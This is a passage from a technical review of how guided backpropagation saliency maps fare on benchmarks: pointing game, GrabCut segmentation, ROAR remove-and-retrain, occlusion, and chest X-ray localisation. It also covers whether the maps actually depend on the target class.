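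A map that ignores the class can score even higher. Suppose 70 photographs contain one kind of object, 30 contain two, and a method always points at the most prominent object. It hits all 70 targets in the first group and 30 of the 60 in the second, for 100 hits out of 130, or 77%. Guided backpropagation's 82.3% on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that its maps depend on the target class.

The difficult photographs are a better test because the target is small and something else is in the picture, so a method that always picks the most prominent object will often pick the wrong one. Guided backpropagation's accuracy fell by 14.4 points on ResNet-50 and 22.8 on VGG-16, while Grad-CAM's fell by 8.0 and 12.6. Some of the loss is unrelated to class, because small objects are harder to hit. The accuracy of always pointing at the centre of the picture fell by 27.2 points.

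The two versions of excitation backpropagation differ only in the contrast step at the top of the network, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of class. On ResNet-50, contrast added 6.2 points on all photographs and 10.7 on the difficult ones. On VGG-16, it added 4.6 and 9.2. Telling the classes apart therefore helps in this game, and it helps more when there are two classes to confuse.

Guided backpropagation still scored 67.9% on the difficult photographs with ResNet-50, which is high for a method whose maps hardly change with the target class. Overlapping annotations may be part of the reason. A point on a rider's leg may also lie inside the box around the horse and so count for both, and the 15-pixel margin makes this more likely. The strongest point could also move from one object to the other while the rest of the map stays the same, which would leave the rank correlation close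 to 1.

The 82.3% and 67.9% also come from maps taken at an inner layer, not from the pixel-level guided maps that people usually publish. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 did best at the third of the network's four main groups of layers. The pixel map did best only on VGG-16, where it had the lowest score of the five methods in the table on both sets of photographs.

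Selvaraju and colleagues modified the pointing game so that it also penalises maps for absent classes. They made maps for a network's five most likely classes and counted a class as rejected if its map's strongest value was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation 60.30%. They did not report a score for guided backpropagation, for which this version would be a much harder test.

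### Separating the foreground from the background

Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to cut whole objects out of pictures. They made a map for the highest logit and passed it to GrabCut, an algorithm that uses colour to separate an object from its background. They tested this on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn object outlines. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurry blob for every picture.

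The table shows the results by two measures. Intersection over union is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines, divided by the area inside at least one of them. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels that the prediction correctly places inside or outside the true outline.

| Map given to GrabCut | Intersection over union, AlexNet | Intersection over union, VGG-16 | Pixel accuracy, AlexNet | Pixel accuracy, VGG-16 |
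|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.82 | 82.45 |
| DeSaliNet (guided backpropagation's ReLU rule) | 55.57 | 56.25 | 82.31 | 83.29 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 | 75.85 | 76.52 |
| Fixed blob | 46.27 | 46.27 | 78.97 | 78.97 |

The deconvnet scored about 2 points better than the blob on the first measure and 2 to 3 points worse on the second. This is consistent with its almost uniform response across the image when the signal starts from a logit.

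The other two methods did nearly as well as an earlier system (57.3 and 84.4) trained on bounding boxes and outlines, which is impressive for classifiers trained only on image labels. But the task does not require identifying an object's class. Only 215 of the 445 categories in the test set were among the 1,000 classes the networks were trained on. For many pictures, the target logit must therefore have belonged to the wrong class, and the maps still located the object. This makes the maps good for locating objects in general, but it is also what one would expect if the target class hardly matters.

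DeSaliNet's sharper maps had no clear advantage over the plain gradient's fuzzy ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps, because a map that shows only an object's edges can leave holes in the middle.

### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to test a map is to remove the pixels it marks as important and check whether the network classifies the picture less accurately. But the network wasn't trained on pictures with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall whichever pixels are removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measures this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%.

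Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks. It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by a map, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch on the altered training pictures. Lower accuracy on the altered test pictures indicates a better map. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, for ImageNet and for collections of bird and food photographs.

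| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |

Guided backpropagation did worse than both random choice and an edge detector on all three collections. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal. In their detailed results, however, when they removed only 10% of the pixels, guided backpropagation lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points more than random choice on all three collections.

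On Birdsnap, accuracy rose from 55.47% with half the pixels removed to 59.76% with 90% removed. The signs in the map probably explain part of this. A guided map contains negative values because the last backward step multiplies the signals by filters that contain negative weights. When pixels are ranked by signed value, the last 10% are the most negative, and many of these probably lie along the edges of the bird. Removing the "top" 90% would then leave an outline. Squaring the values, so that only their size counts, made guided backpropagation 8.43 points better at 90% removal, slightly better than random choice.

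*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the class. This could even penalise class-sensitive maps, because if the map for "heron" always removes a heron-shaped set of pixels, a new network can learn to recognise the hole.

A map's smoothness also affects how it scores when pixels are removed. On small CIFAR-10 images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels according to guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or DeepSHAP did not reduce accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM and several other methods reduced it earlier. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage, and smoothing the maps from its own method brought them level with Grad-CAM. Presumably,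 a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot fill in a whole missing part, such as a head.

The poor ROAR scores are thus weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than they look. They are also little help in judging whether the maps depend on the target class, because ROAR uses one map per picture and never compares the maps for two classes. A method that removed the main object from every picture would score extremely well without any information about the target. In the last row of the table, averaging squared guided maps turned one of the worst methods into one of the best, even though it does not restore the negative signals that the backward pass discarded. On Birdsnap, this method and a close variant that uses the variance instead were the best.

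*GANMEX* (2020) adapts ROAR to pairs of classes. It removes the pixels that a map marks as evidence for one class over the other, then trains a classifier to tell just those two classes apart. This comes closer to testing whether a map depends on the target class, particularly if one removes few pixels. For zebras and horses, a map that concentrates those few pixels on the stripes should score better than one that spreads them over the whole animal.

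Another test leaves the network unchanged, covers small patches of the picture one at a time, and records how much the target score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with such occlusion results on 2,510 PASCAL pictures. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying the guided backpropagation map by the class-dependent Grad-CAM map clearly raised the correlation, although some of the gain may come from Grad-CAM being coarse, as occlusion maps are. A test for class information would cover the same patches and check whether the "dog" map predicts the fall in the "dog" score better than the "cat" map does.

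### Chest X-rays with expert annotations

Medical images are harder, because the finding may be faint and the viewer can't always judge whether a map looks right. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. For each collection, they trained an Inception v3 network to classify the X-rays by whether the condition was present.

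They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the annotation ranks above every pixel outside it. For comparison, they used the average of all the annotations in the training and validation sets. This "average mask" is the same for every patient and needs no classifier.

On pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142, and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly from it. On pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions. Networks trained to locate the findings did much better than guided backpropagation, scoring 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.596 on pneumonia.

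Arun and colleagues also compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks with random weights. Training significantly improved guided backpropagation's maps for pneumothorax but not for pneumonia (p = 0.6), which the random networks' maps located about as well as the trained networks' maps did.

Guided backpropagation barely passed the cascading randomisation test. To pass, the map had to end up no more similar to the original than the maps of two different patients are to each other. The maps stayed too similar until the randomisation reached the lowest layer, which agrees with the erratum by Adebayo and colleagues.

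A map can score low against the annotations and still represent the network faithfully. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, can reveal the condition while lying mostly outside the annotated area. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful map should highlight it and will score lower as a result. A map can also match the annotation while the network relies on something else.

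### Whether the maps are repeatable

If two networks with the same design and training data give very different maps for the same patient, a doctor can't rely on either map. Arun and colleagues used SSIM to measure how similar the maps from two networks were, counting anything above 0.5 as a pass. Guided backpropagation passed on pneumonia but failed on pneumothorax when they compared two separately trained Inception v3 networks. It failed on both conditions when they compared Inception v3 with DenseNet-121, another common design.

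*Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), a review, reports that Eitel and Ritter (2019) had more favourable results for brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. They trained the same network several times and compared the average maps. The maps from guided backpropagation, LRP and gradient times input differed about a tenth as much as those from occlusion, and LRP was the most consistent. Averaging hides differences between individual maps, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Arun and colleagues' result.

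Repeatability is also easy for a method that largely copies its input. An edge detector, for example, is perfectly repeatable. Repeatability therefore can't make up for a lack of class sensitivity, though poor repeatability is still a separate problem.

### Current medical use, and what one figure can support

Doctors may still find guided backpropagation maps convincing. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated the method highly as an explanation.

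Medical papers still present the maps as explanations of a particular output. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* defines a separate guided map for each class and writes it as the derivative of that class's logit, but guided backpropagation changes the ReLU rule, so the map is not that derivative. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes* applies guided backpropagation to brain scans of people with Parkinson's disease to find regions relevant to "the model's differentiation between classes", the purpose for which the evidence is weakest.

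Surveys can make the evidence for guided backpropagation look stronger than it is. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* lists accuracies of 93.7% for classifying brain scans and 99.0% for heart images under guided backpropagation, but these figures appear to measure the classifiers rather than the maps. The same survey mentions that Böhle and colleagues found guided backpropagation less effective than other methods for showing Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

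Suppose a paper shows an X-ray whose only finding is pneumonia, and the guided backpropagation map is bright over the affected part of the lung. The figure supports the claim that the network's filters responded to something there and that the response reached the higher layers. If the map matches this patient's annotation better than the average mask does, it may also help a reader find the abnormality.

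The figure does not show that the affected area raised the pneumonia score. The network might have detected the area but based its decision on something else, such as signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine, which is more common for patients in hospital. The figure also cannot show whether the method ignores the class, because it contains only one finding, like a photograph of a single dog.

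Two easy checks would make such a figure more informative. The first is to cover the bright area and see whether the pneumonia score falls more than it does when an equally large area elsewhere is covered. The second is to make the map for a different diagnosis or, if the network has only one output, to start the backward pass with −1 instead of 1. If the bright area stays in the same place, the caption should describe it as a region that the network detected, not as the reason for the diagnosis.
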